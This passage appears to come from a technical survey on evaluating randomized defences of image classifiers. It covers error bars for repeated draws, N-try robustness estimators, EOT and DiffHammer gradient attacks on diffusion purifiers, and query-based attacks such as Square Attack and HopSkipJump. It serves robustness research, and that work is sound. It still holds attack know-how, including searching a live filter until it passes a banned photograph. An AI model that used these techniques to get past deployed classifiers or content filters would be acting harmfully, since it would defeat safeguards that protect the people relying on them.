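*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) applies this formula to language models that write code. The formula also holds for pictures.

With one draw per picture, the variance is simply $R_1(1-R_1)/S$, because $\sigma^2$ and $v$ always add up to $R_1(1-R_1)$. A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors to each side. For a measured robustness of 50% on 256 pictures, the size of Wang and colleagues' Imagenette test set, that is

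$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{256}} = 0.061,$$

or about 6 percentage points. The true figure could therefore be anywhere from 44% to 56%. With 512 pictures the margin is 4.3 points, and with all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures it is 1 point.

The next table assumes a robustness of 50% with $\sigma^2 = 0.15$ and $v = 0.10$.

| Test | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| 256 pictures, 1 draw each | ±6.1 points |
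| 256 pictures, 10 draws each | ±4.9 points |
| 256 pictures, unlimited draws | ±4.7 points |
| 512 pictures, 1 draw each | ±4.3 points |
| 2,560 pictures, 1 draw each | ±1.9 points |

Doubling the number of pictures narrows the interval more than any number of extra draws whenever $\sigma^2$ is larger than $v$. Zhou and colleagues measured both quantities for 16 language models on 99 programming problems, with five runs per problem. For the median model, unlimited repetition would have narrowed the interval by only 14%, because the models mostly passed a problem every time or failed it every time. Repetition would help more with a defence whose results vary between draws on many pictures.

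New pictures are expensive in this field, however, because the evaluator has to attack each one. If attacking a picture costs $c_p$ and a scoring draw costs $c_d$, the best number of draws per picture for a fixed budget is

$$n^* = \sqrt{\frac{v\,c_p}{\sigma^2 c_d}}.$$

Du and colleagues' attack on CIFAR-10 took 100 steps and averaged each gradient over 20 draws, so it ran the defence 2,000 times per picture before any scoring. If attacking a picture takes 2,000 times as much computation as one scoring draw, the values in the table give an $n^*$ of about 37. The exact number matters little. With the same total computation, ten draws give an interval less than 2% wider than $n^*$ draws do, but a single draw gives one 27% wider.

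### Which interval to report

A common mistake is to pool all the draws and treat them as independent. In the example, ten draws on each of 256 pictures would then count as 2,560 observations, with a margin of 1.9 points. The correct margin is 4.9 points for a claim about pictures in general, and 1.2 points for a claim about only those 256 pictures, because their selection then adds no error. In Zhou and colleagues' data, the pooled interval was typically half the correct width for new problems and twice the correct width for the fixed set.

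The evaluator can base an interval for pictures in general on the standard error, which is the standard deviation of the $S$ per-picture scores divided by $\sqrt{S}$. This interval covers both sources of error, as well as the randomness of the attack if every picture had its own independent run. The evaluator can also use the bootstrap, which involves drawing $S$ pictures from the test set with replacement, recomputing the score, repeating this a few thousand times and reporting the middle 95% of the results. In Zhou and colleagues' simulations, bootstrap intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time, compared with only 60% to 72% for pooled intervals.

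For a claim about the fixed set, the standard error is $\sqrt{\hat v/(nS)}$, where $\hat v$ is the average over pictures of

$$\frac{n}{n-1}\,\hat p_c(1-\hat p_c)$$

and $\hat p_c$ is the share of correct draws on a picture. This needs at least two draws per picture, since a single draw cannot show how much the answers vary.

Draws matter more when the evaluator compares two defences on the same pictures, because difficult pictures lower both scores and much of $\sigma^2$ cancels. Suppose each defence has the values in the table, and the difference between their $p_c$ varies across pictures with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the defences share the same 256 pictures, the margin on the difference is 5.6 points with one draw per picture and 2.1 points with ten. If each defence gets its own 256 pictures, the margin is 6.9 points with ten draws. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM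 Evals*, found the same pattern in paired comparisons of language models, where variation between answers to the same question was usually larger than variation between questions.

### Estimating N-try robustness

Estimating N-try robustness requires several draws per picture, however many pictures there are. One draw per picture gives information only about the average of $p_c$, and defences with the same average can differ widely in N-try robustness.

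Wang and colleagues proved that an unbiased estimate of a picture's N-try robustness, $p_c^N$, exists only if the number of draws $n$ is at least $N$. The expected value of any estimate based on $n$ draws is a polynomial in $p_c$ of degree at most $n$, so it cannot equal $p_c^N$ for every $p_c$ when $n$ is smaller than $N$.

The usual estimate raises the share of correct draws to the power $N$. Wang and colleagues proved that it is too high on average when $n$ is no larger than $N$. In fact it remains slightly too high for any number of draws if $N$ is at least 2 and the defence is sometimes wrong, because $x^N$ curves upwards and lucky runs raise the average more than unlucky runs lower it. For a picture with $p_c = 0.9$, the true ten-try robustness is 35%, and the usual estimate averages:

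| Draws on the picture | Average estimate of ten-try robustness |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 5 | 63% |
| 10 | 51% |
| 20 | 43% |
| 100 | 37% |

The unbiased estimate comes from a simple idea. Any particular $N$ of the $n$ draws are all correct with probability $p_c^N$, so the share of all possible groups of $N$ draws that contain no error also has this average. If $m$ of the $n$ draws were wrong, the groups without an error are those chosen from the other $n - m$ draws, and the estimate is

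$$\hat R_N = \binom{n-m}{N} \Big/ \binom{n}{N}.$$

For example, suppose 2 of 20 draws were wrong and $N$ is 10. A random group of ten draws contains neither error if both are among the ten left out, which has probability $\frac{10}{20} \times \frac{9}{19}$, or 24%. The usual estimate is $0.9^{10}$, or 35%. The evaluator computes $\hat R_N$ for each picture and averages the results.

If $n$ equals $N$, the estimate is 1 when every draw is correct and 0 otherwise. Wang and colleagues' ten-try scores, which use ten draws, are therefore already unbiased. Extra draws make the estimate steadier. For a picture with $p_c = 0.9$, going from 10 draws to 20 reduces its standard deviation from 0.48 to 0.29.

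Their results for DiffPure show how large the error from single draws can be. In the attack that left 46.3% of the pictures with mixed results, one draw per picture gave an estimated robustness of 59.6%, while robustness over ten tries was 41.7%. The paper's text swaps these two labels, which must be a mistake, because it also describes the one-draw estimate as 17.9 points too high, and surviving ten tries can't be more likely than surviving one. Neither figure matches the paper's main results, in which the full attack at the same limit left DiffPure with 42.54% robustness on single draws and 22.66% over ten.

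Wang and colleagues also tested the usual estimate for an attacker with five tries, using one to ten draws. One draw seriously underestimated the risk and two gave widely varying results, but with five or more the estimate stayed close to the reference value. The remaining bias was presumably small because many pictures had a $p_c$ near 0 or 1, where the usual estimate is nearly right.

An evaluator who cannot run $N$ draws can assume a shape for the distribution of $p_c$ and extrapolate. Zhou and colleagues fitted a beta distribution, a two-parameter family of curves between 0 and 1. Fitted to two of the five runs, it predicted the share of problems passed on all five to within 2.3 points on average, but this test used the same problems and some of the same runs. On new problems, the fit to all five runs was no more accurate than reusing the share observed on the old ones. The prediction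 also depends on the assumed shape, which is hard to check with few draws.

Even $N$ draws give only a rough estimate of $p_c$ for any one picture. If ten out of ten draws are correct, the exact (Clopper-Pearson) 95% interval for $p_c$ still extends down to 69%. A picture with $p_c = 0.69$ would survive ten tries only 2.5% of the time. The average over hundreds of pictures can still be accurate, because the errors on individual pictures largely cancel.

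### What averaging over 50 draws does

Du and colleagues scored DiffPure on the same 60 attacked pictures in three ways: with a single purification of each picture, with the network's outputs averaged over 30 purifications, and with its outputs averaged over 50.

| Purifications averaged | Robust accuracy in three trials | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.33%, 56.67%, 58.33% | 5.36 points |
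| 30 | 55.00%, 58.33%, 60.00% | 2.55 points |
| 50 | 55.00%, 56.67%, 58.33% | 1.67 points |

Three trials are too few to measure a standard deviation well, but the change is in the direction theory predicts. The 1.67 points measure only how much the score varies on those 60 pictures. For pictures in general, the 95% margin on a score of 57% from 60 pictures is about 12.5 points. Without an attack, accuracy with 50 purifications was exactly 90% in all three trials, yet a score of 54 out of 60 is compatible with a true accuracy from 80% to 95%.

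Averaging also changes the defence being measured. Du and colleagues define the defence as the average of the network's outputs over all possible purifications, and approximate it with 50. A deployed system that purifies each picture once is a different classifier. Their energy-based purifier was 72.16% accurate on unaltered pictures with one purification and 85.69% with 50. Under attack, its accuracy was 7.84% with one and 6.08% with 50. The drop in accuracy under attack grew from 64 points to 80, mostly because the averaged system was more accurate on unaltered pictures.

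An evaluator who wants a steadier estimate for the single-draw system should score each of the 50 draws separately and report the share that were correct. This reduces the noise without changing the quantity being estimated.

### Stopping early without losing the guarantee

Attacks on purification defences are slow. Du and colleagues' attack on DiffPure took nine days for 510 pictures, so evaluators have good reason to check results as they come in and stop once the answer is clear. An ordinary 95% interval isn't valid for this, because its coverage is guaranteed only for a single look at a sample size chosen beforehand. Someone who checks a test with a 5% error rate at ten evenly spaced points, and stops at the first significant result, will raise a false alarm about 19% of the time. Stopping at the first misclassification is an extreme case of the same problem.

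Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, introduced a test that permits a look after every draw. Suppose the evaluator wants to know whether a saved picture fools the defence on 20% of draws or on 60%. The test keeps a running ratio that starts at 1:

1. After a wrong draw, multiply the ratio by 0.6/0.2, or 3.
2. After a correct draw, multiply it by 0.4/0.8, or one half.
3. Stop and conclude 60% if the ratio reaches 20, or 20% if it falls to 1/20.

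The test ends if the first three draws are wrong or the first five are correct. If the true rate is 20%, the ratio has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, and the same limit applies to the opposite error. If the true rate is 60%, the test takes about eight draws on average, while a test with a fixed number of draws needs 17 to keep both errors below 5%. However, Wald's test only chooses between the two rates. The share of wrong draws when it stops is a biased estimate of the true rate, and the test could choose either rate for a picture whose true rate is 40%.

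A confidence sequence suits an evaluator who wants an estimate. It gives a new interval after every draw, and with 95% probability all of these intervals contain the true value at once. The evaluator may therefore stop for any reason and report the current interval. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* offers a simple construction, which divides the permitted error $\delta$ among all possible stopping points. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), the interval after $t$ draws extends to each side of the average by

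$$b_t = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta_t)}{2t}}, \qquad \delta_t = \frac{6\delta}{\pi^2 t^2}.$$

The values of $\delta_t$ add up to $\delta$, so the chance that at least one interval misses the true value is at most $\delta$. After 1,000 draws, the margin is 9.5 percentage points, compared with 3.1 for an ordinary interval at a rate of 50%. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) gives a narrower interval, which stays within twice the ordinary width over a very wide range of sample sizes.

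*Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) builds a confidence sequence from imaginary bets. For each possible value of $p_c$, a gambler starts with one unit of money and bets on the draws at odds that would be fair if that value were true. Reaching 20 units is strong evidence against the value, so the 95% interval excludes it. After ten correct draws in a row, this interval extends down to 62%, compared with 69% for an interval planned for exactly ten draws. Voráček used the method to decide whether CIFAR-10 pictures met a required level of robustness under randomized smoothing. At the smallest size limit tested, it needed an average of 531 draws per picture, while an earlier method with only four permitted stopping points needed 1,976.

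The same methods work across pictures, provided that the evaluator attacks them in random order. Suppose a paper claims 70% robust accuracy and a new attack reduces it to 45%. If the evaluator scores one draw per picture, the betting method would typically rule out 70% after about 40 pictures. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) extends the idea to leaderboards, so that every intermediate ranking keeps its error guarantee.

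### When the draws are not independent

These formulas assume that each draw uses fresh randomness. If the evaluation program resets the seed before every run, ten draws on a picture are one draw copied ten times. The ten-try score will then equal the single-try score, and no picture will have mixed results. An online service that returns a stored answer to a repeated query has the same effect. A lack of mixed results is therefore a good reason to check the code, though a nearly deterministic defence can also produce it.

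Draws can also be correlated across pictures. A program may apply one noise pattern to a whole batch, so an unlucky pattern affects many pictures at once. If the draws on any two of $B$ pictures in a batch have correlation $r$, the part of the variance that comes from the draws grows by a factor of $1 + (B-1)r$. With 256 pictures and a correlation of only 0.02, this factor is 6.1, so that part of the standard error is about 2.5 times larger. Some networks also normalise each picture using averages over its batch, so the output for one picture depends on the others in the batch. Shuffling the batches and testing again can reveal this dependence.

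Fresh draws don't help if the evaluator then selects among the scores, as Wang and colleagues' pseudocode does by returning the lowest score over all attack steps. If $p_c$ stayed at 0.9 throughout 150 steps with ten draws each, the lowest single-try score would most likely be 60%. The picture from the chosen step therefore needs a new set of draws, just as a picture chosen from many candidates does.

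A defence that the evaluator can reach only over the internet may change during the test. Zhou and colleagues sent all five runs of each problem in one batch and found no sign that the run number mattered, with pass rates differing by at most 1.4 points. They didn't know the order in which the provider had processed the requests, so they couldn't rule out a gradual change. They recommend recording the time of each request or deliberately mixing the order. If an evaluator makes all the first draws on Monday and all the second draws on Friday, any change between those days will look like randomness in the defence.

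## How can an evaluator tell real robustness from an attack confused by noise?

Random draws affect the search for an adversarial example as well as its score. An attack such as PGD computes the direction in which to change each value in the image, and with a nondeterministic defence the result differs on every run. If the attack fails, the defence may be robust, or the attack may have followed poor directions.

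### Averaging the gradient over several draws

Suppose that, for one value in the picture, the gradient has mean $\mu$ over all draws and standard deviation $s$. PGD uses only the sign. If the gradient is roughly normally distributed and $s$ is ten times $\mu$, a single draw gives the right sign only 54% of the time. EOT averages the gradient over $m$ draws, with random numbers $r_1, \dots, r_m$, before each step:

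$$x_{i+1} = \mathrm{Proj}_B\Big(x_i + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\Big(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \nabla_{x_i} L_{r_j}(x_i, y)\Big)\Big).$$

Averaging $m$ gradient draws divides the standard deviation by $\sqrt{m}$, so the average has the right sign 62% of the time with 10 draws and 84% with 100. An attack of $k$ steps then requires $k \times m$ gradients.

Taking more steps also averages out the noise, since wrong moves partly cancel. The table shows the probability that the value ends up on the right side of its starting point, assuming its mean gradient stays the same and the value never reaches the limit.

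| Attack | Gradients | Right direction overall |
|---|---|---|
| 100 steps, 1 draw each | 100 | 76% |
| 1,000 steps, 1 draw each | 1,000 | 99% |
| 100 steps, 10 draws each | 1,000 | 99% |

Restarting the first attack ten times also takes 1,000 gradients but doesn't combine them. If all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image behave this way, each restart moves about 76% of them in the right direction, and the best of ten restarts will do little better. An evaluator should therefore reduce the noise in the gradient before repeating a failed attack. This fits the general advice of Tramèr and colleagues to stay close to plain gradient descent and add complexity only when simpler attacks fail, because a simple attack's failure is easier to diagnose.

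The number of draws makes a large difference to measured robust accuracy. When Liu and colleagues attacked DiffPure with 20 steps of PGD, its robust accuracy was 69.04% with one draw per step and 55.96% with ten. With 200 steps and 20 draws it fell to 48.93%, so the 20-step attack had not reached its full strength. Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of steps to check whether the attack improves. The evaluator should double the number of draws too when the defence is nondeterministic.

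### Starting with the randomness switched off

Carlini and colleagues also suggest a way to find out whether noise is the reason an attack fails:

1. Fix the random numbers to one value, and use it both to attack the defence and to test the result.
2. If the attack still fails, it is probably not working correctly and needs repair.
3. Once it succeeds, restore the randomness slowly and check that the success rate begins to fall.

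In the third step, the evaluator could let the defence choose from two known noise patterns, then four, then eight. With so few patterns, the attack can compute the average gradient exactly by running all of them. If the attack fails at that stage, errors in estimating the average can't be the cause.

A fixed seed also makes it possible to search without gradients. Lucas and colleagues developed a method that picks one to six directions in which to alter a picture and tests a grid of points along them. They then check whether PGD, restricted to the same directions, causes errors on the same pictures. If the grid search finds errors that PGD misses, the gradients are probably misleading.

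They tried the method on k-Winners-Take-All, a deterministic defence that keeps only the largest signals in each layer of the network. On an undefended network, a single run of PGD broke 92% of the pictures that any of the methods could break, and the grid broke 98%. On the defended network, PGD broke only 63% and the grid 95%. Even 20 runs of PGD reached only 91%. Many adversarial examples therefore still existed on the defended network, but PGD missed them. It would be unsafe to conclude that a defence is robust because the grid finds few adversarial examples, since the grid spans only six directions and a CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 dimensions.

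### Random defences that fall without averaging

Ordinary attacks can break random defences, although many evaluators assumed they could not. In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) reran published EOT attacks, which average gradients over many random draws, on five defences using only one draw per step. For four of the five, they also changed the number of steps, the step size or both. The original attacks had succeeded on 100% of pictures, and the one-draw versions succeeded on 96.1% to 100%. Against random resizing and padding, the one-draw attack used 200 gradients per picture, compared with 30,000 for the original.

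The result for activation pruning was also 100%, but Gao and colleagues reused the code of the 2018 attack, so they probably tested the same incorrect version of the defence, which answered after a single run. This doesn't affect the other four results.

Averaging did help against stronger noise. Gao and colleagues attacked randomized smoothing on ImageNet to make it choose a particular wrong class. The noise level was 0.5, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and each attack used 1,000 gradients per picture. Averaging ten draws at each of 100 steps succeeded on 40.3% of pictures, compared with 34.8% for 1,000 steps with one draw each. Gao and colleagues advise evaluators to tune ordinary attacks first, because a defence looks stronger if only an elaborate attack breaks it.

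### Robustness that disappears as the classifier improves

A random defence often reduces accuracy on unaltered pictures, so its developers usually retrain the network on randomly transformed pictures. This makes the network more invariant, meaning that its answer depends less on which transformation the defence chooses. Gao and colleagues argue that this removes the protection, because if the answer never depends on the transformation, the defended network behaves exactly like the undefended one.

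They proved this trade-off in a simple setting. Each input is a single number, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and a mean of $+1$ for one class and $-1$ for the other. The classifier goes by the sign, and the attacker can move the number by $\varepsilon$. Of the inputs that the undefended classifier gets right, the share that survives an attack is

$$\frac{\Phi(1-\varepsilon)}{\Phi(1)},$$

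where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. The defence adds random noise with mean 1 and standard deviation $\sigma$. This shifts the inputs as well as blurring them, and retraining corrects the shift. The share then becomes

$$\frac{\Phi\big((1-\varepsilon)/\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}\big)}{\Phi\big(1/\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}\big)}.$$

A vote over many draws removes the remaining effect of the noise. The table gives the results for $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $\sigma = 1$.

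| Classifier | Correct without attack | Correct under attack | Share of correct inputs that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
| Noise, no retraining | 71.1% | 60.9% | 85.7% |
| Noise, retrained | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
| Noise, retrained, large vote | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

The last column matches the theorem, since robustness falls back to its original level as the classifier regains its accuracy. But the middle column shows that the noise never helped here, because it reduced the number of correct answers under attack. The share of initially correct inputs that survived the attack rose only because fewer inputs were correct to begin with. Papers that leave out inputs misclassified before the attack can therefore report a gain where a score over all inputs would show a loss.

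Gao and colleagues observed the same trade-off on real pictures with BaRT, a defence that applies several random transformations in a row. Retraining raised its accuracy on unaltered Imagenette pictures above 90%, but also raised the success rate of their attacks to nearly 100%. Against randomized smoothing at high noise levels, targeted attacks were almost impossible before retraining and much more effective afterwards.

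### What the fixed-seed comparisons measured

Lucas and colleagues compared random and fixed-seed defences and concluded that robustness mostly comes from parts of a defence that don't need randomness. Their three results support this to different degrees.

The close match for smoothing is weak evidence, because a vote over many copies gives nearly the same answer whether or not the noise is fresh. The match for the energy-based defence is more persuasive because it held at four size limits, even when the defence refined a single noisy copy and so had nothing to average.

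DiffPure's robust accuracy with fresh noise was 88%. Liu and colleagues measured its accuracy without any attack at 89.26%, so the attack on the fully random version probably had almost no effect. With one seed, DiffPure still classified 67% of pictures correctly under attack, which, by Carlini and colleagues' check, suggests a problem with the attack. With three seeds, accuracy was already 88%, although an attacker could easily average the gradient over three known noise patterns at every step. Lucas and colleagues describe no such averaging, so their attack may have used a different pattern at each step.

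Liu and colleagues later ran a more revealing test on the DDPM purifier, which adds random noise both before and during purification. They gave the attacker the exact noise the defence would use during scoring. The test used CIFAR-10 pictures and limited the attacker's changes to an L-infinity norm of 8/255.

| Noise the attacker knows in advance | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 47.27% |
| Initial noise only | 45.41% |
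| Noise during purification only | 35.25% |
| Both | 16.80% |

An evaluator who fixed only the initial noise would have found a difference of two points and might have concluded that randomness hardly mattered. For the DDIM purifier, which adds noise only at the start, an attacker who knew that noise could remove almost all the robustness. A fixed-seed test therefore has to fix every source of randomness.

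In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, Liu and Wei (2025) found a similar drop with their own implementation. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was 71.9% under plain PGD, 59.3% with averaged gradients and 23.7% when the attack and the test used the same fixed noise. On ImageNet, it was 59.0% with averaged gradients and 29.5% with fixed noise, even without averaging.

They also altered pictures to attack the purifier under one fixed noise pattern, then tested them under another. The purifier classified 77.4% correctly, only about 8 points fewer than without an attack. Alterations made for different patterns had an average similarity of 0.08, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. An alteration made with EOT had a similarity of 0.17 to one made for a particular pattern.

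### Hidden weakness or real protection?

Liu and Wei conclude that most of the apparent robustness is gradient masking, meaning the noise keeps the attack from finding a good direction. They count robustness as genuine only if it survives when the noise is fixed. Liu and colleagues agree that purification itself is poor at removing attacks, but they treat the unpredictability as a protection in its own right, because a real attacker normally can't know the next random draw.

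The two sides are partly describing different quantities. Let $c(x', r)$ be 1 if the defence classifies the altered picture $x'$ correctly with random numbers $r$, and 0 otherwise. An attacker who knows $r$ can choose a different alteration for each draw, while one who doesn't must choose a single alteration for all of them. Even if both search perfectly,

$$\mathbb{E}_r\Big[\min_{x'} c(x', r)\Big] \le \min_{x'} \mathbb{E}_r\big[c(x', r)\big].$$

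Suppose a defence chooses between two equally likely noise patterns. One alteration fools it only under the first pattern, another only under the second, and none works under both. An attacker who knows the pattern always succeeds, while one who has to guess it succeeds half the time. No improvement in the attack would close this gap, so a gap like the one between 47.27% and 16.80% doesn't prove that the noise hid a weakness.

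It doesn't prove that the protection is real either. The 47.27% is only an upper bound. When Liu and colleagues ran the attack for 200 steps with 20 draws, the figure fell to 41.02%, with the noise still unknown to the attacker. Part of the original gap therefore came from a weak attack, and a better one might reduce the figure further.

In another experiment, the attacker had 128 noise patterns and averaged the gradient over all of them. The resulting alteration raised the loss much less than one made for a single known pattern. Because the attacker had every pattern, sampling error can't explain the difference, which is evidence that the protection is real. However, the experiment used a single-step attack on 128 pictures and measured the loss instead of the error rate. A longer search might have found an alteration that works under many of the patterns.

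The figure an evaluator should report depends on how the defence uses its random numbers. Carlini and colleagues allow fresh noise to stay secret, so if the defence draws new noise for each query, the evaluator should report the figure for noise the attacker doesn't know. If the defence reuses a seed that the attacker could learn, the figure for known noise applies. If it votes over many draws, any single noise pattern matters little, and the evaluator should attack the vote as a whole. The report should always state what the attacker knows about the randomness.

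### Can averaging cancel out the useful gradients?

EOT works best when one alteration fools the defence on most random draws. Wang and colleagues argue that purification often breaks this condition, and that averaging gradients across draws then leads the attack in the wrong direction. They call this the gradient dilemma.

As a simple example, let the alteration be a number $u$ between $-1$ and $1$. Half of the draws are wrong only if $u$ is above 0.8, and the other half only if it is below $-0.8$. The attack climbs the loss $-(u-1)^2$ for the first half and $-(u+1)^2$ for the second. The average gradient is

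$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(-2(u-1)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(-2(u+1)\big) = -2u,$$

which pulls $u$ towards zero, where no draw is wrong. If the attack followed only the first half, it would reach $u = 1$ and fool the defence half the time. More draws don't help, because they only estimate the pull towards zero more accurately. Wang and colleagues proved that averaging fails in this way whenever two groups of draws each have a single sharp peak in their loss and the peaks are far enough apart.

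The DiffHammer attack searches for the largest group of draws that one alteration can fool. At each step, it estimates how likely each draw is to belong to that group and gives the likelier ones more weight in the average. To save time, it sends the weighted gradient back through one representative purification instead of all ten.

On CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255, DiffPure's single-try robustness was 52.73% under PGD with ordinary averaging and 42.54% under DiffHammer. GDMP's figures were 49.41% and 41.64%. The two attacks performed about the same when an adversarially trained network classified the purified images. With DiffPure and a network trained by the AWP method, robustness was 53.30% under PGD and 53.65% under DiffHammer. Wang and colleagues attribute this to adversarial training, which makes the gradients conflict less.

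Kassis and colleagues reply that standard attacks work well once the gradients are correct. In their tests, DiffHammer's selective weighting weakened the attack. They also found that the DiffHammer code used an incorrect approximation of the purifier's gradients. If Wang and colleagues ran PGD on the same code, some of DiffHammer's advantage may have come from coping better with faulty gradients.

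The reply weakens the evidence for the gradient dilemma in DiffPure but doesn't refute the theorem. Single-try robustness depends on the average probability of an error, and an attack that truly maximised this average could not do better by ignoring some draws. The theorem instead covers attacks that maximise an average loss, which can favour a compromise that causes no errors on any draw. Kassis and colleagues base their formal argument on an attack that lowers the average probability of the true class, which is a different objective. Two groups of draws could still conflict in another defence, even with correct gradients.

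An evaluator can test for a conflict by increasing the number of draws per step. If the only problem is noise, the attack should keep improving until the average is accurate. An early plateau could mean that there is a conflict or that the defence is robust, so the evaluator can then compare ordinary and selective averaging, using the same gradient code and the same number of gradients for both.

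### Errors in the gradient code

Purification runs a network many times in a row, and storing everything needed to compute the gradient can exceed the computer's memory. Many programs therefore save only the picture after each step and recompute the rest when they work backwards. Kassis and colleagues found five problems in earlier programs:

- Evaluators averaged over too few draws, partly because standard attack programs purified the copies one at a time.
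- Rounding in a widely used software library could make the backward pass run the network at slightly different time steps from the forward pass.
- Some programs didn't reuse the same random numbers in the backward pass. This has little effect on DiffPure but can distort the gradient of defences whose guidance depends on the noise.
- For defences such as GDMP, which use the original picture to guide purification, the programs left out the part of the gradient that passes through this guidance.
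- DiffHammer's code used an approximation to the gradient and departed from the published method for computing it.

Most of these errors can make a defence look stronger without producing an error message. A fixed seed offers a simple way to look for them. The evaluator picks a random direction $v$ and a small number $h$, runs the defence on two slightly altered pictures, and checks whether

$$\frac{L(x + hv) - L(x - hv)}{2h} \approx v \cdot \nabla_x L(x).$$

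The left side needs no gradient code, so a clear mismatch over several directions points to a mistake in the backward pass. The check can't detect when an attack uses too few draws, because each draw's gradient may be correct while the average is still too noisy.

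## What changes when the attacker can only send queries and see answers?

PGD needs the network's weights to compute gradients. Someone attacking an online service usually sees only its answers, and has to use them to work out which changes to a picture help. Researchers call such attacks query-based. Against a nondeterministic defence, noise can mislead the search, and every query in the search is also a try against the live system.

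### Searching by scores or by labels

Some services return a score for every class. The attacker can then compute the margin $L$, which is the true class's score minus the highest other score, and try to push it below zero. One method estimates the gradient. For a random direction $u$ and a small number $\eta$, the attack computes

$$\frac{L(x+\eta u)-L(x)}{\eta}\,u$$

and averages the result over many directions. NES, an attack from 2018, works this way. Square Attack, which is part of AutoAttack, uses random search instead: it proposes a change $u$ and keeps it if $L(x+u)$ is lower than $L(x)$.

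Other services return only a label. A label-only attack starts from a picture so heavily altered that the classifier gets it wrong, then moves it towards the original. HopSkipJump, a well-known example, repeats three steps:

1. Search along the line between the altered picture and the original, halving the interval each time, until it finds the boundary where the label changes.
2. Query many random points around that boundary point. Their labels indicate in which direction the wrong class lies.
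3. Take a step in that direction and return to step 1.

Noise disrupts random search because a lucky low margin makes a bad change look like progress, and an unlucky high one makes the attack discard a good change. Nguyen, Lao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks*, analysed how often this happens. Suppose the true changes in the margin are normally distributed around zero, and the defence adds a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is $\rho$ times as large. The attack then makes the wrong choice with probability

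$$\frac{\arctan \rho}{\pi}.$$

This is 25% for $\rho = 1$ and 40% for $\rho = 3$, and it approaches 50% as the noise grows. Averaging ten draws of each picture divides $\rho$ by $\sqrt{10}$, which reduces the 40% to 24%.

The binary search in HopSkipJump is more fragile, because one wrong label permanently sends it to the wrong part of the line. If 5% of labels are wrong, a ten-step search receives all correct labels only about 60% of the time.

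### Where the boundary lies when labels are random

If the label at a point can change from one query to the next, no single query can show which side of the boundary the point is on. Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021), in *PopSkipJump*, therefore define the boundary as the points where the true class and the adversarial class are equally probable. Let $t$ run from 0 at the altered picture to 1 at the original. They model the probability of the true class along this line as

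$$p_c(t) = \epsilon + \frac{1-2\epsilon}{1+e^{-4s(t-z)}},$$

where $z$ is the position of the boundary, $s$ is how sharply the probability changes there, and $\epsilon$ is the rate of random errors far from it. Their attack, PopSkipJump, keeps a probability distribution over these three numbers. It queries the point that should reveal the most about them, updates the distribution and repeats. From the estimated noise, it then calculates how many queries step 2 needs.

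In a test on 500 handwritten digits, replacing 5% of the labels at random made HopSkipJump's alterations 3.5 times as large. PopSkipJump's alterations grew by only 5%, while its median number of queries rose from about 14,000 to 18,000. Against published random defences, PopSkipJump matched HopSkipJump's results on the undefended network, but at high noise levels it could need a million queries. Noise of this kind makes a label-only attack need more queries without making the classifier much more robust, so a test that stops at 10,000 queries can overstate the classifier's robustness.

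Simon-Gabriel and colleagues used the classifier's true probabilities to move each final picture to the boundary, then measured its distance from the original. They did not re-test the pictures on fresh draws. With two classes, a picture on the boundary fools the defence half the time, but an attacker who can resend a picture can succeed with a lower error rate. With $s = 10$, $z = 0.6$ and $\epsilon = 0$, the boundary is 40% of the way from the original to the starting picture, but the error rate reaches 5% at 33% of the way. An attacker willing to submit the picture 20 times on average could therefore use an alteration 18% smaller.

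### Two ways to count a success

When an attacker searches on the live system, a wrong answer may already be what they wanted, such as a filter passing a banned photograph. Stopping at the first error is then the right rule, provided that the picture is within the limit on how far it may differ from the original. This condition matters because label-only attacks begin with pictures far outside that limit.

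If the attacker instead needs a picture that works reliably, for example to share it with others, a wrong answer only makes the picture a candidate. The evaluator has to score that candidate on fresh draws, or the two stopping biases will affect the score again. *Certifiable Black-Box Attacks with Randomized Adversarial Examples* (2024) takes this view of success, and its attack guarantees a minimum success probability for its examples before it queries the target.

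Under either rule, the query budget should include every call to the system: repeated queries for averaging, checks on candidates, the search for a starting picture, and failed attacks. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2024) argues that evaluators should also consider how long the attack runs on the attacker's own computer. This affects PopSkipJump, which recalculates its estimates after each query in its boundary search.

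### Random noise inside the network

Nguyen and colleagues proposed defending a network by adding Gaussian noise to its features near the final layer. They tested 1,000 images from each data set with an L-infinity limit of 0.05, or about 13/255. On ImageNet, 10,000 Square Attack queries reduced the accuracy of a network called DeiT to 0% without the defence and 69.1% with it.

They counted an attack as successful only if the picture fooled the defence on most draws. To decide whether to stop, they repeated the query nine times and stopped only if at least five answers were wrong. These nine queries did not count towards the budget. This check filters out most lucky errors, but the same nine draws decide both when to stop and whether the attack succeeded, and the paper reports no test on fresh draws. If the program ran this check at each of 1,000 steps, a picture that the defence got wrong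 on 10% of draws throughout would have a 59% chance of passing at least once.

They also ran Square Attack with a single draw at each step, so one chance error was enough for the attack to succeed. On ImageNet, the robust accuracy of ViT, another network, was 44.8% after 10,000 queries, compared with 60.2% under the majority rule. The counting rule probably explains most of this gap. The runs also differed in some other way, because the undefended network scored 10.3% in one and 5.7% in the other after 1,000 queries, and the counting rule cannot affect its score.

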